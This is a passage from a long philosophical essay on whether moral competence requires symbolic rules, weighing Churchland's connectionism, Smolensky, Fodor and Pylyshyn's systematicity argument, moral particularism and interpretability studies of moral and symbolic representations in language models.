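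The comparison explains why moral learning is slow and why lists of rules make poor moral education. It doesn't exclude unconscious rules, since the adults who couldn't explain their trolley judgements may have been following some. Chess is also an awkward example, because every chess master knows explicit rules about how the pieces move, and skill consists of choosing well among the moves those rules allow. Morality might similarly combine plain prohibitions such as "don't hit" with a practised ability to notice when a joke has started to hurt someone.

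Morality also differs from sport in that someone who breaks a promise owes the other person a reason, while a player doesn't have to justify a good pass. Giving such reasons is part of moral competence, and it is partly a verbal skill.

### The time it takes to apply rules

Churchland's third argument is that a basketball player who memorised 10,000 rules couldn't find the relevant one in time to use it. According to Churchland, no repeating process in the brain runs faster than about 100 cycles a second. If the player checked one rule per cycle, he would need about 100 seconds to go through the list, whereas people recognise an emotion in a few tenths of a second.

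Churchland illustrates the problem with chess programs. If each player has about 30 possible moves, there are 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences in which each side moves twice. With four moves each, there are about 656 billion, and a computer checking 100 million sequences a second would need almost two hours to check them all. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but he points out that computers run about a million times faster than any cycle in the brain.

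These figures don't show that finding the right rule takes too long. A chess program spends its time searching through possible games, which it can do with rather few rules. Someone who notices a theft doesn't need to consider billions of possible futures.

The argument also assumes that a brain would have to check rules one after another. But Churchland himself stresses that the brain performs trillions of small operations simultaneously, which is how the face network can process a whole image in a couple of steps. A brain could check rules the same way, using, say, 10,000 small circuits, each testing for one condition, such as somebody taking something that belongs to another person. All the circuits would receive the scene at once, and the one whose condition fit best would trigger a response. This system would apply rules almost as quickly as a network compares prototypes.

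All three are good arguments against the idea that people behave morally by consulting a list of sentences. But the mechanism could still contain rules, so the arguments don't establish step 3.

Churchland also discusses two patients with brain damage. One, whom researchers call Boswell, lost the ability to recognise negative emotions in faces after an infection damaged his temporal lobes. Although his eyesight was fine, he gave innocent explanations of pictures of violent or threatening scenes. Prototypes can explain this, but so can rules, because "don't frighten people" is no use to someone who can't tell that a person is frightened.

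The other patient, EVR, was a respected accountant and a faithful husband until surgeons removed a tumour from the front of his brain. His IQ was still 140, but within six months he had lost his job through irresponsibility, made damaging financial decisions and driven his wife to divorce him. Someone that intelligent could presumably still say how a responsible person behaves. If so, knowing the rules wasn't enough to make him follow them. But the operation had disconnected his planning from his emotional reactions, so he may have lost the motivation to behave well while keeping his moral categories.

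### What people can do with stated rules

In *Word and Action*, the philosopher Andy Clark (2000) responded to accounts like Churchland's by arguing that moral thought depends on how several factors interact, and especially on people's use of language as a tool. In his view, neither rules nor know-how based on examples can explain moral thought on its own.

Deliberating together shows what language adds. Suppose three teachers must decide what pupils may do when a classmate has taken something from them. One thinks of theft, another of a timid child standing up for himself, and the third of a fight. The teachers cannot compare their brain activity directly. Even if they could, two brains with different histories may represent the same category by different patterns, so the others could not interpret one teacher's pattern.

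They can, however, compare proposals. One suggests that pupils should always tell a teacher and never take the thing back themselves. Another asks what pupils should do on the bus, where there is no teacher, and the group agrees on an exception. The resulting rule covers pupils none of them had in mind, and a parent who missed the meeting can read it and object. People can also share examples by telling stories, but a story leaves open which of its features matter, whereas the rule makes clear that a teacher's presence does. Aunt Betty could not have taken part in this meeting, even though she could divide pastries fairly.

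Churchland welcomed Clark's essay as "a step forward from which there should be no retreat". He agreed that moral thinking involves an interplay between wordless processes in the brain and a largely verbal "scaffolding" in the social world. He wrote that this scaffolding extends and improves the brain's own processes, and that an account that considers only the brain misses something vital.

This is a considerable concession, because if people judge better when they can state and discuss rules, then part of adult moral competence depends on rules, even if those rules exist in conversations and law books rather than in neurons. In his later paper, Churchland still urged readers to think of connections between neurons instead of rules. The two positions are compatible if the later one concerns only what happens inside the head. But people also use language in their heads when they are alone.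 For example, a girl might remember her father's words and wonder whether they apply to a borrowed magazine, which is the same kind of reasoning the teachers did aloud.

### Looking for moral regions in language models

Churchland could not measure the moral regions he proposed, but researchers can record the activity of every unit in a language model. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites Schramowski and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that such models organise moral judgements internally in ways that agree with people's views of right and wrong. Yu and colleagues looked for more specific categories, using Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

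The study covered 14 openly available models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Seven were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other seven were versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions. For each of the five concerns, the researchers collected about 200 one-sentence scenes, such as a girl laughing at a pupil who forgets her lines in a play. They collected a similar number of scenes in which someone merely breaks a convention. Another language model wrote many of the scenes, and experts checked them.

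The researchers fed each scene to a model and recorded the pattern of activity at the last word or word fragment, in every layer. They then calculated a direction in activation space for each concern:

direction for care = average pattern for care scenes − average pattern for breaches of convention

In the haircut example, subtracting the prototype of teasing from the prototype of cruelty gives the direction (0.6, −0.6). An act lies further along this direction when the first unit is more active and the second is less active. To test whether their directions applied to ordinary writing, Yu and colleagues took Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern and calculated how far each post lay along each direction.

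In every base model and for all five concerns, posts about a concern tended to lie further along its direction than comparison posts did, but the difference was modest. One of the study's measures is the chance that a randomly chosen post about a concern scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison post, which would be 50% if the direction were useless. The median across base models was 61% for authority, the most distinct concern, and 56% for loyalty, the least distinct.

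Even these figures somewhat overstate how well the directions separate the posts, because the researchers used the layer that worked best for each model and concern. In the smallest Llama base model, posts about a concern typically scored lower than the comparison posts in a third of the layers, on average across the five concerns. Yu and colleagues describe the directions as "highly separable", which seems too strong.

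The five concerns also varied in how distinct they were from one another. Loyalty and authority almost merged in all 14 models. In 12 of them, fairness was closer to authority than to care, although the theory usually groups fairness with care. Yu and colleagues suggest that this comes from training, which rewards models for compliance, and don't regard it as evidence against the theory as an account of human morality.

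The study also shows that moral categories can form without anyone labelling acts as right or wrong, since the base models had already acquired them by predicting text. Further training strengthened some distinctions and weakened others. These results give Churchland's view some support, but the method cannot show that the models have prototypes in his sense. Subtracting one average from another gives a direction whenever two groups of texts differ, even if neither group forms a compact region around a centre.

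It is also unclear how moral these categories are. The researchers used a technique called a sparse autoencoder to describe each pattern as a combination of a few components from a very large stock. Some of the components associated with care were what one would hope for, including separate ones for physical suffering and emotional distress. But the list for one model also includes a component for healthy low-calorie food and another for injuries and safety risks. A region for texts about people's wellbeing isn't a region for cruel acts, because it covers both hurting someone and looking after them, and a system has to distinguish the two to identify an act as cruel.

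### Information that a network has but doesn't use

Finding a clear moral region in a model's activity shows that the information is there, but the region might have no effect on the model's judgements. For example, the 80 middle units of a trained face network could easily preserve some information about whether a person wears glasses, and an observer could train an extra unit to read it, perhaps very accurately. But if the connections to the five output cells give this information no weight, the glasses don't affect which emotion the network outputs.

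Changing the activity is a better way to find out whether a category matters. Yu and colleagues added or subtracted a direction in a model's activity while the model answered a questionnaire about moral values. They kept the change to at most a fifth of the usual size of the activity in the layer they changed. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the change. In the 11 models the researchers checked, scores on a general-knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points, so the intervention didn't simply disrupt the models.

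How easily an observer could detect a category in the smaller instruction-trained Llama model did not match how much that category affected the model's answers. Posts about fairness overlapped with the comparison posts, and in some layers they fell on the wrong side. Yet pushing the model along the fairness direction changed its answers about fairness four-fifths as much as pushing it along the care direction changed its answers about care. Pushing it along the authority direction changed its answers about authority less than a fifth as much.

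The questionnaire measured which values a model endorses in general, so the experiment doesn't show whether these directions affect its verdicts on particular acts. It shows that a direction can influence the answers, but not that the model relies on it when nobody interferes.

A stricter test would erase the differences between cases along a direction and check whether the model's moral judgements got worse. Subtracting the same amount from every case doesn't erase these differences. In the haircut example, it would move all the acts towards teasing, but the cruellest would still rank as the cruellest, and the network would still have the information that distinguishes them.

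## What it means to say that neurons do not process symbols

A language model can represent cruelty as a direction in its activation space without storing the sentence "cruelty is wrong". The direction is a pattern across thousands of units, and the model uses it by multiplying and adding numbers. Step 2 of the argument is a similar claim about brains, that the processing behind moral competence is sub-symbolic. Step 3 is the conclusion that moral competence needs no symbolic rules. Whether this follows depends on what a symbol is and where in the brain one looks for it.

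### Items, combinations and form

Symbolic processing uses discrete items, each with its own meaning. The items combine into larger expressions, whose meaning depends on the items and their arrangement. The operations on these expressions depend on their form. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) describes a machine that writes expressions on a tape. Whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, the machine writes P. Given "Ann lied and Ben stole", it would write "Ann lied". Because the machine responds only to the form of the expression, it needs no information about what lying is and can do the same with new expressions.

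A simple network could draw the same conclusion with a unit labelled "Ann lied and Ben stole" that excites another labelled "Ann lied". The two units are only connected, whereas the longer expression on the tape contains the shorter one. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that the labels have no effect on what the network does. The unit with inputs for harm and consent would compute the same totals if somebody relabelled the inputs "rain" and "umbrella".

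*On the proper treatment of connectionism*, by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky (1988), gives the standard account of sub-symbolic processing. In this account, single units stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use. A concept such as theft is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. The units affect each other only through numbers.

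Smolensky uses coffee to show how this differs from having a symbol for each concept. Suppose a network represents a cup of coffee by features such as "hot liquid", "burnt odour", "upright container with a handle" and "brown liquid with curved sides". Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup leaves a pattern for coffee that still includes the curved sides, which the coffee has only because it is in a cup. Doing the same with a can of coffee would leave a similar but not identical pattern, whereas the word "coffee" is the same in "cup of coffee" and "can of coffee".

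Smolensky describes each connection in a sub-symbolic system as a soft constraint. A positive connection between two units means that if one is active, the other should be too, but other connections can override it. Only the whole set of connections determines what the network does, so the system has nothing quite like a rule that applies on its own.

### The rule interpreter and the intuitive processor

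Smolensky accepts that people sometimes use rules. He distinguishes a conscious rule interpreter from an intuitive processor. The rule interpreter follows instructions one at a time, as a new pupil might follow a classroom notice telling her to ask before borrowing scissors. People can discuss stated rules, such as the teachers' rule about theft, and a novice can follow them before she has any experience.

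The intuitive processor handles perception, practised movements, fluent speech and most other skilled behaviour. Many cognitive scientists had assumed that it also follows rules, but unconsciously. Smolensky rejects this assumption, but his objection doesn't apply to theories of grammar that describe only what a competent speaker knows. A moral grammar of that kind could therefore be correct even if intuitive moral judgement were sub-symbolic.

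Smolensky lists several reasons why researchers had become dissatisfied with unconscious rules. Programs built on them were too inflexible to match human experts, common sense was hard to write down as rules, and the approach had revealed almost nothing about how brains represent knowledge. He says he is formulating the connectionist position, which models the mind with networks, rather than defending its scientific merits. He calls the motivation for it a "hunch" and expects a substantial test to be at least a decade away. His paper explains what step 2 means but provides little evidence that it is true.

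In his account, the rule interpreter runs on the same network as intuition. Suppose the pupil has memorised "If you want someone's scissors, ask" as a pattern of activity. When she wants the scissors, the part of the pattern that represents the condition becomes active, and the connections restore the rest, including the instruction to ask, which she then follows. With practice, other connections come to lead directly from wanting the scissors to asking for them, and she asks before she could recall the rule.

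A rule can therefore help someone learn a skill that they later perform without it. This would explain how an adult can follow a norm without thinking of any rule, even if they first learned it from explicit teaching. But Smolensky notes that people can also use stated rules to check their intuitions, and a system without such rules would lose this check.

Sub-symbolic learning can produce mistakes that look like evidence of a rule. Young English speakers often say "went" correctly, then start saying "goed", and later return to "went". They seem to have learned the rule "add -ed" and applied it too widely. Smolensky discusses a network model by Rumelhart and McClelland that offers another explanation. At first the child knows few verbs, many of them irregular, and the connections reliably produce "went". As she learns more regular verbs, the connections that produce "-ed" become strong enough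 to interfere. She then needs more practice with "go" to build connections that cancel the ending. Similarly, a child who objects when her brother gets an injection from a nurse may have overextended a norm against hurting people without forming a rule.

### What transistors can and cannot show

The statement that neurons do not process symbols can mean at least three things:

- The *single-neuron claim* says that no neuron is itself a symbol, or a rule for handling symbols.
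- The *no-symbols claim* says that no level of the brain's organisation works by manipulating symbols.
- The *approximation claim* says that a symbolic description of the brain can be roughly right, but an exact one has to refer to graded activity below the level of concepts.

Suppose a library's computer runs a program with the line "if a book is late, charge 10p a day". No transistor in the computer follows this rule, because each one responds only to voltages. Someone who examined a single transistor would learn nothing about library fines. Yet if the librarian changes 10p to 20p, the fines double. The rule is part of how the computer works, but at the level of the program rather than the transistor.

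When someone argues that a feature of neurons prevents brains from processing symbols, Fodor and Pylyshyn ask whether an ordinary computer, which does process symbols, has the same feature in its circuits. Their example is the VAX, a computer of the time. Brains perform huge numbers of operations at once, but electrical pulses also pass through a large part of a VAX every time it reads from memory. Brains spread information over many cells, but a computer can also store neighbouring symbols in widely separated places. Churchland based his argument about 10,000 rules on the slowness of neurons, but we can infer little from that slowness about which rules a brain could run unless we know how its circuits would carry them out.

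Most of the evidence that neurons work by graded activity supports the single-neuron claim. The equivalent claim is true of the transistors in the library's computer, so the single-neuron claim cannot establish step 3. Step 3 requires the no-symbols claim, the approximation claim, or direct evidence that moral judgement uses no rules.

The comparison with a computer doesn't show that the brain runs a program either. A river, too, is made of parts that follow no program, and the river as a whole doesn't follow one. A system's behaviour can also fit a rule that the system doesn't store, as with the harm-and-consent unit. *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* gives the example of a cyclist, who has to turn the handlebars to stay upright so that the curvature of her path is proportional to her angle of lean divided by the square of her speed. Few cyclists have heard of this rule, and it would be rash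 to conclude that they all calculate with it unconsciously.

Smolensky places his units at a level between neurons and concepts. Like neurons, they have graded activity and store knowledge in adjustable connections. But neurons also send discrete signals over long distances, use many kinds of signal and are affected by where their connections lie. The units in most connectionist models of his time had none of these features, so a successful model of this kind would not settle what happens in neurons.

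### A law that only seems to be inside

If the approximation claim is right, a rule can describe someone's behaviour very well without causing it. Smolensky compares symbolic and sub-symbolic models with classical and quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics describes the movement of a ball very well, but its laws are only approximately true of the particles that make up the ball. On this view, sub-symbolic networks aren't simply the hardware that runs an exact symbolic program.

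He illustrates this with a network that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when one resistance increases. Under Ohm's law, voltage equals current times resistance, so if the resistance goes up and the current stays the same, the voltage must go up. Some of the network's units represent changes like these, and many others each represent one permitted combination of changes. No unit represents Ohm's law itself. The units adjust to one another hundreds of times before the network settles on an answer to a single problem.

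Given a well-posed problem and unlimited time, the network always gets the right answer, so an observer who saw only such cases might conclude that it followed Ohm's law as a strict rule. With less time, it is more likely to make a mistake. If the information is contradictory, it satisfies as many constraints as it can, even if this means violating Ohm's law. The network shows how soft constraints can produce lawlike behavior, but it doesn't show how a network could learn that behavior, because the designers built in its expertise by hand.

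Moral judgement might work the same way. A woman who ordinarily never takes other people's things may seem to follow a strict rule, until she has to decide quickly between two people who both have a claim to an umbrella. If she then weighs several considerations and reaches an imperfect compromise, this would fit the approximation claim, but it wouldn't refute symbolic theories. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that symbolic systems can also apply rules to varying degrees, let several rules act at once, and choose between them using continuous quantities. They add that connectionist models of the time failed just as ungracefully as symbolic ones.

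If the approximation claim is true of intuitive moral judgement, it supports step 3, since the rules would summarise the judgements without producing them. Smolensky limits the claim to intuition. He thinks a symbolic description can be reasonably precise when people consciously apply rules, so he doesn't accept the no-symbols claim. His account also implies that the teachers who worked out what pupils should do about theft on the school bus were using symbols.

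### Ann wronged Ben

Fodor and Pylyshyn have a more direct argument that minds use symbols. They call a mind systematic if its ability to think certain thoughts comes with the ability to think related ones. Their example is that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". With a moral example, the argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who can think that Ann wronged Ben can also think that Ben wronged Ann.
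2. This is no coincidence, so a theory of the mind must explain why the two abilities come together.
3. The best explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts, arranged differently, and that the mind responds to the arrangement.
4. Parts that keep their meaning in different arrangements, and processes that respond to the arrangement, are what make a system symbolic.
5. So the mind processes symbols.

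Someone who had memorised English sentences one by one from a phrase book could know what "Ann wronged Ben" means and have no idea what "Ben wronged Ann" means. Native speakers are never like that, which is why the second premise needs an explanation. Fodor and Pylyshyn would bet that the same holds for animals without language, so that any animal that can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle can also learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square. If they are right, symbols would not depend on speech, and Churchland's examples of chimpanzees and wolves would not count against their view.

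The first premise is less secure for thoughts that don't make equal sense both ways round. "The river harmed Ann" is easy to understand, but "Ann wronged the river" is at best hard to understand. We can allow for this by restricting the premise to cases where both names refer to suitable things. The premise also concerns what people can think, not what they are willing to believe. A man who never admits that he has wronged his wife can still understand her when she says that he has.

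Moral judgement depends on representing who did what to whom, because that determines whom to blame. Suppose a network has one unit each for Ann, Ben and wronging. All three units are active both when Ann wrongs Ben and when Ben wrongs Ann, so both cases produce the pattern (1, 1, 1). A network that compared this pattern with prototypes would treat the two cases alike, whatever its prototypes were.

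One solution is to have a separate unit for each person in each role: Ann as wrongdoer, Ann as victim, Ben as wrongdoer and Ben as victim. "Ann wronged Ben" is then (1, 0, 0, 1), and "Ben wronged Ann" is (0, 1, 1, 0). The network can now tell the two sentences apart, but they share no active units. If a trainer corrects only the weights of active inputs, as in the example with harm and consent, teaching the network about "Ann wronged Ben" doesn't change how it responds to "Ben wronged Ann". Fodor and Pylyshyn make a similar objection to a proposal by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. They argue that if "Ann as wrongdoer" and "Ann as victim" are separate units with no shared part, nothing explains why anyone who can think of Ann in one role can also think of her in the other.

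*Systematicity redux* sets out the dilemma their argument poses for defenders of networks. If a network cannot explain why thought is systematic, it is inadequate as a theory of the mind. If it explains this by implementing a *language of thought*, a system of mental representations structured much like sentences, it offers no alternative to symbols. Touretzky (1987), in *Issues in Symbol Processing*, had already distinguished networks meant to replace symbol processing from networks that carry it out, and he and Hinton had built a network of the second kind, which interpreted rules. Someone defending step 3 cannot rely on a network that carries out rules, though an engineer may be happy with one.

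### Roles in a pattern of numbers

Smolensky replies that the systematicity argument works only against networks where one unit stands for a whole concept. When a concept is a pattern over many units, the pattern for a complex thought can contain smaller patterns for its parts, at least approximately.

A small code shows how this is possible. Let Ann be the pattern (2, 1) and Ben the pattern (1, 3). To represent someone as the wrongdoer, write each of their numbers twice. To represent someone as the victim, do the same but put a minus sign before the second copy. Then add the two patterns:

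| | Wrongdoer | Victim | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann wronged Ben | (2, 2, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 3, −3) | (3, 1, 4, −2) |
| Ben wronged Ann | (1, 1, 3, 3) | (2, −2, 1, −1) | (3, −1, 4, 2) |

The four numbers in the last column are the activities of four units. No unit stands for Ann, Ben or either role, and two of the units have the same activity in both cases. Yet the network can recover the wrongdoer by averaging the first two numbers and then the last two. The averages are (2, 1) for the first sum, which is Ann, and (1, 3) for the second, which is Ben. An average is a weighted sum with weights of one half, so ordinary units can calculate it. The same weights also work for new people. If Cal is (4, 0) and wrongs Ann, the sum is (6, 2, 1, −1), and the averages are (4, 0).

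It is debatable whether this network uses symbols. Ann contributes the same numbers whenever she has the same role, and the procedure for finding the wrongdoer works for anyone, as one would expect of a symbol system. But Fodor and Pylyshyn require the parts of a complex symbol to be physically present in it, and a sum doesn't contain its terms in that way, just as 7 doesn't contain 3 and 4. So the dilemma may not cover every case, since a network could be systematic without containing symbols in their strict sense. I chose the numbers myself, so the code doesn't show that a network would discover such a method on its own.

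### Networks that learn to combine

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tested whether training could give a network this ability. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a network on a changing stream of tasks that all require it to combine familiar parts in new ways. In one task, a network might learn what some made-up words mean and then have to interpret a new combination of them. The words would mean something else in the next task, so memorising answers wouldn't help and the network has to get better at combining parts in general. Lake and Baroni also compared the network with people in experiments, and concluded that networks can be as systematic as humans if training optimises them for it.

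A neural network can become systematic after special training, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks that neural networks cannot be systematic. It only partly answers Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted to know why thought is *always* systematic, because the network could presumably have remained unsystematic after different training. Perhaps ordinary life gives every child suitable training, since the same people are wrongdoers, victims and bystanders at different times. The result also leaves open whether the network develops symbols inside or becomes systematic in some other way.

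### The case for a language of thought

There is also evidence about people. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The best game in town*, surveyed research on perception, on children, on animals and on social thinking, along with computational models of the mind. They conclude that a language of thought keeps turning up in all these fields. They identify six properties of such a language, which the thought that Ann wronged Ben can illustrate:

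- It has discrete parts, such as Ann and Ben.
- Ann is the same part whether she is the wrongdoer or the victim.
- "Wronged" is a predicate that takes two arguments, one for each role.
- Logical operators can apply to the thought, as in "Ann did not wrong Ben".
- The thought can enter into inferences about many subjects, such as whether Ben will come to Ann's party.
- Its content is abstract, so that it can cover a lie as well as a shove.

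They treat these properties as a cluster and describe the language of thought as one format among others. Their conclusion therefore conflicts with the no-symbols claim but not with the view that much of the mind is sub-symbolic. Hartshorne, in a commentary, agrees that language-like representations are part of the best account of the mind, but argues that nobody can understand them apart from the rest of it. This is compatible with prototypes and learned aversions playing a large part in moral judgement.

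### Symbol-like mechanisms inside language models

Researchers have also looked for symbols inside artificial networks. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama3-70B, an openly available language model, works out an abstract rule from examples. They found a three-stage process. Each stage depends on attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one place in a text to another.

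Suppose the model reads "da mi da, ko lu ko, fe ti" and has to continue the sequence. In the early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* convert each syllable into a variable according to how it relates to the others. Each of the first two groups becomes A B A, even though their syllables differ. In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use these variables to predict that the next one is A. In the later layers, *retrieval heads* find the syllable that A stands for in the current group, and the model writes "fe".

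The same procedure would work for a simple moral pattern. Suppose Ann breaks Ben's kite and apologises, and then Cal tears Dee's book. The model could use the procedure to predict that Cal will apologise, treating him as the wrongdoer even if it had never seen his name in that role. However, Yang and colleagues studied abstract patterns rather than moral ones, and only in a single model. They suggest that reasoning in neural networks depends on the emergence of such mechanisms, but results from one model cannot establish such a broad claim.

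Discrete states may also appear in other kinds of task. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes research by Chen and colleagues, who found what they call implicit discrete state representations in the internal activity of models solving multi-digit arithmetic problems. The finding may not carry over to moral judgement, which often lacks the exact answers that arithmetic has.

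*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that symbolic mechanisms developed in networks trained from scratch on abstract, rule-following sequences like those that Yang and colleagues had used. The networks had no human text to learn from, which makes it less necessary to attribute language models' symbolic mechanisms to the grammar, logic and stated rules in such text.

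How the symbolic mechanisms developed depended on the training data. Networks trained on a small vocabulary and few rules at first solved the task without symbols, using what the researchers call first-order statistics, roughly how often particular items occur. After further training, the same networks developed symbolic mechanisms. The researchers compare this with *grokking*, in which a network finds a more general solution long after it has mastered its training examples. The networks did not need tendencies built into their design to develop these mechanisms.

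These experiments weaken the inference from learning by example to having no rules. A network of graded units can start with a non-symbolic solution and end with a symbolic one without being told a rule. If children do the same, step 1 could be true and step 3 false. Still, the heads in these networks calculate with graded numbers, and the symbolic description may be only approximate. One could test this by checking the networks' mistakes. A strict variable should work equally well for every name, so a model that found the wrongdoer less reliably when the names were rare or similar would be closer to Smolensky's picture.

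### Representing a case and judging it

Even if people represent moral cases in symbols, they may not use symbolic rules to judge them. Fodor and Pylyshyn stress that a symbolic system need not contain explicit rules that guide its behaviour. A pupil who sees Johnny take the banana could represent who took it and who owned it in a language of thought, and then judge the event by how closely it resembles typical thefts. This would explain how ownership becomes part of the pattern, which the prototype theory doesn't do. It would also make the no-symbols claim false without refuting step 3.

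An experiment could help to separate the question of whether a language model uses roles to judge a case from the question of whether it also uses a rule. Researchers could give the model a story in which Ann wrongs Ben, replace its internal activity for the two roles with activity from a story in which Ben wrongs Ann, and see whether it now blames Ben. If the blame moved for any pair of names, the model would be using roles. To find out whether it was also using a rule, researchers would have to look at what happens after it has identified the roles.

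Step 3 may therefore be true, but the graded activity of neurons is weak evidence for it. The rest of the argument depends on step 3 less than it seems to. Step 3 matters to step 5 mainly as a reply to the worry that moral competence needs symbols and that neural networks cannot have them. If networks can develop symbolic mechanisms from examples, they might acquire moral competence even if it requires rules.

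## Whether moral judgement can be learned if there are no principles

A learner can find true moral principles only if some exist. Philosophers called particularists doubt that any do, or that anyone needs them. They hold that moral judgement does not depend on true general principles, whereas generalists hold that it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, perhaps the strongest defensible version of particularism allows that there may be some moral principles. It treats them as crutches that a morally sensitive person wouldn't need and that might even lead her into error.

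### Reasons that change sides

The main argument for particularism starts from the *holism of reasons*, the claim that a feature counting in favour of one act may count against another, or not count at all. If a boy gives his sister a kite and she loves it, her pleasure is a reason for giving it to her. But if he puts a spider in her bed because he enjoys hearing her scream, his pleasure makes the act worse.

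Holists have names for the ways circumstances affect a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates them with a funny remark. A remark's humour may be a reason to make it, but only if the listeners will appreciate it, so a receptive audience is an *enabler*. If the remark is also offensive, this may *defeat* the reason, and then the humour doesn't count in the remark's favour at all. If everyone is unduly gloomy, the mood *intensifies* the reason, because a joke would be especially welcome.

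Exceptions to moral principles are common, and exceptions to those exceptions are not unusual. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, this is the chief motivation for particularism. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) give an example in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, although they argue against particularism. We hear that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and decide that she was right. Finally, we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our first judgement.

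Even if reasons can change sides, they may do so in a regular way. A small network shows how. Suppose one of its units outputs 1 when an act both gives pleasure and makes somebody suffer, and 0 otherwise. If "both" stands for this number, the output unit could compute

total = suffering − pleasure + (2 × both) − 0.5

and output "wrong" when the total is above zero, as in the four-case example. When nobody suffers, pleasure lowers the total from −0.5 to −1.5. When somebody suffers, pleasure raises it from 0.5 to 1.5. Pleasure changes sides, but the pattern is easy to state: pleasure counts in favour of an act unless the act makes somebody suffer, and then it counts against.

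Generalists therefore deny that holism supports particularism. They point out that Kant arguably held a similar view about happiness, that it counts in favour of an act only if the act is consistent with the moral law. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, replies that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". Whether they would be accidents depends on what goodness is. If being good is simply being a pleasure without malice, it is no accident that malicious pleasures are not good.

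### The argument from shared patterns

Jackson, Pettit and Smith's case against particularism is based on how people learn moral words. It runs roughly like this:

1. People learn words such as "right" and "wrong" from a finite number of cases.
2. They can then apply these words to new cases, and they often agree about them.
3. This is possible only if the cases share a pattern that learners can pick up.
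4. Moral judgements respond to descriptive information, such as who died and who had promised what, so descriptive terms must be able to capture the pattern.
5. A pattern in descriptive terms that separates right acts from wrong ones is a moral principle.
6. So there are moral principles.

The third premise is hard to deny. If somebody had labelled the cases in the four-case example by tossing a coin, a learner could infer nothing about the tattoo from the labels for the shove, the crayon and the passer-by. A big enough network could memorise any number of such labels, but its answers to new cases would be no better than guesses. Two people who had memorised the same labels would agree about the next case only by chance.

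The fourth premise does not follow from the claim, accepted by almost all philosophers, that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. A gigantic list of every possible act, described in full detail and marked right or wrong, would satisfy that claim. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, both sides generally agree that such a list is not a moral principle, partly because it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing. Nor could anyone learn it from a few examples. Jackson, Pettit and Smith therefore need the facts about learning to argue that there is a principle and not just a list.

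Those facts may support only a weaker conclusion, because people agree about typical cases of theft and cruelty but disagree about abortion and about pushing a man in front of a trolley. If they agree only about typical cases, the pattern need only cover those cases, and a generalisation with many exceptions would be enough to explain the agreement. The philosopher Ravi Thakral thinks moral principles are generalisations of this kind. "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is true even though it has many more exceptions than "mosquitoes have wings", and "stealing is wrong" might likewise be true even though stealing is sometimes permissible.

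### Ways to resist the argument

In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, Dancy (1999) answers the charge that a particularist cannot explain how people acquire moral concepts. He argues that even if people acquire these concepts from examples, the similarities between the examples need not be ones that only a generalist can accept. According to the philosopher Marcello Guarini, Dancy also suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules. A network does follow rules when it computes its outputs and adjusts its weights, but these rules are about numbers, not killing or promises.

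Dancy's suggestion helps only if a "rule" is something in the learner's mechanism. The four-case network stored no moral rule, but its labels still followed a pattern. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that there must be such a pattern in the cases, and a network that generalises well is further evidence for it. So networks could support the claim that moral competence needs no symbolic rules while counting against the claim that there are no principles.

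Other particularists reject the fourth premise. They accept that cruel acts have something in common, their cruelty, but think that only someone who already has the concept of cruelty can see it. Described in purely descriptive terms, the acts would show no pattern. The philosopher John McDowell similarly compares moral knowledge with perception. In his view, a good person knows what to do on each occasion because of how she sees the situation, not because she applies universal principles.

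This claim, that moral concepts are "shapeless" in descriptive terms, can be weak or strong. In the weak version, the meaning of "cruel" does not include a description that picks out cruel acts, but someone who examined enough of them might still find one. In the strong version, no such description exists. Only the strong version blocks the argument, but it makes learning mysterious, because a small child who doesn't yet have the concept of cruelty must somehow learn it from blows, tears and laughter. Particularists could reply that she doesn't start with bare descriptions, because other people's distress already matters to her, but distress can itself be described.

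A neural network could be used to test the strong version. If a network received only descriptive information and correctly identified cruel acts that were not in its training data, its weights would amount to a description of what those acts have in common, though that description might have a million terms and be impossible for anyone to understand.

That possibility casts doubt on the fifth premise. Guarini calls a claim or a list of conditions *surveyable* if people can use it as a premise when they reason about what to do. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he describes a surveyable standard as one of limited length and complexity. "Don't take what another child is using" is short and simple enough to be surveyable, unlike a neural network's million weights.

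Whether a pattern too complex for anyone to take in counts as a principle depends on what principles are for. Some philosophers want a principle to explain why acts are right, and others want it to guide people's decisions. "Buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market but gives an investor little guidance, while "have a diversified portfolio" gives guidance but explains little about success. A pattern with a million terms might explain which acts are cruel, but no parent could teach it and no child could follow it. Generalists who want only an explanation could accept it as a principle, but it would be of little use to those who think people need principles to decide what to do.

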